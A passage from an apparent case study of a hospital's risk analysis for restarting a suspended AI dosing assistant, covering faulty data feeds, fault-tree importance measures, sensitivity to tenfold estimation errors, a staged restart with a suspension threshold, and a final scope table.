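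The hospital and the reviewer had agreed beforehand that if an excluded item failed, the team would test every other item excluded for the same kind of reason. Five others had been excluded because nobody had changed them. Four worked, but the fifth, which supplies kidney test results, used the same login as the weight feed and had stopped on the same day. Doctors reduce the doses of many drugs when a patient's kidneys are failing, so the stopped feed could also have caused serious harm.

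The team repairs both feeds and adds a date to each value. It also changes the assistant so that it won't suggest a dose based on an outdated weight or kidney result.

### If the probabilities are wrong by a factor of ten

The team can test its decisions by dividing the original values of w, g and s by ten, leaving them unchanged, or multiplying them by ten, in all 27 combinations. The value of h doesn't matter here, because it cancels out of the other parts' scores and the pharmacist's FV is always 1.

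The decision to include all four parts holds in 26 of the 27 combinations. The model, the pharmacist and the table stay above at least one threshold in all 27. The dose-limit rule falls below both thresholds in one, where the model and the rule are ten times better than the team thought and the table is ten times worse. Even there, the rule's RAW is 1.99, so that result doesn't justify dropping it.

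The table also keeps a higher RAW than the model in every combination, because the rule can catch a model error but not an error in the table. That difference comes from the design of the service and doesn't depend on the estimates. The reasons for checking the log, the library and the feeds don't depend on the estimates either.

The division of effort between the model and the table is less stable. With the original figures, model errors account for 83% of the risk, but if s is ten times higher, the table accounts for 67%. So the team shouldn't use FV to decide how much of the table to read. A program can do most of the comparison, so the team may as well check every entry.

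After the repairs, the estimate is 0.6 harms per 100,000 orders, below the limit of one, but a tenfold error in w, g, h or s would put it over the limit. If w or g is ten times higher than estimated, the figure is 5.1. If h is ten times higher, the pharmacists catch nothing and the figure is 6. A tenfold error in s raises it to 1.5. The hospital therefore can't justify a full restart from these numbers alone.

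It can start with one department that writes 100 orders a day. Harm would be far too rare to measure there, but the team can count the dangerous suggestions that the rule blocks. The rule should block about 0.7 a week if w is 0.001, or about 6.7 if w is 0.01. The team decides to suspend the assistant again if the rule blocks four or more in the first week. This gives about a 0.5% chance of stopping unnecessarily if the estimate of 0.001 is right, and about a 90% chance of stopping if w is ten times higher.

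Someone has to read each blocked order, because the rule will also stop some correct doses. The hospital can't detect a wrong table entry or an inattentive pharmacist from the count, so it needs to review the log daily and keep planting wrong doses. Many of the planted doses should involve dangerous drugs. In *Predicting clinically significant medication errors*, pharmacy staff detected 98.5% of the reported errors in the low-risk group but only 85.6% in the high-risk group.

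### The final list

The table gives the hospital's final scope, including three of the items that it still leaves out.

| Item | Reason | Depth before restart | If the estimates are wrong by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It caused the stop, and the vendor changed it | Rerun 10,000 orders, read every new error and test unusual number formats | Stays on the list |
| Pharmacist's check | Pharmacists are out of practice, and every harm requires a missed check | Practise with planted errors until they miss no more than 10% | Stays on the list |
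| Drug table | One wrong entry can affect the model and the rule | Compare every entry with a separate reference | Stays on the list |
| Dose-limit rule | It is the only automatic protection against model errors | Submit 1,000 wrong doses and confirm that it blocks rather than warns | Stays on the list, despite one borderline result |
| Conversion library | It changed, and three parts use it | Follow 20 known weights through to the model, the rule and the screen | No effect |
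| Audit log | Staff need it to find faults and affected patients | Find ten test orders and confirm that an alert arrives | No effect |
| Weight and kidney feeds | The reviewer's finding led the team to both faults | Compare the values for every current patient with the original records | No effect |
| Left out: infusion suggestions | They stay switched off | Confirm that the assistant refuses to make them | Stay off until the vendor fixes them |
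| Left out: monthly cost report | Finance staff confirm that nobody uses it for treatment | None, but check the first report after restart | No effect |
| Left out: training videos | They have no connection to orders or patient records | Try once to reach an order from the video server | No effect |
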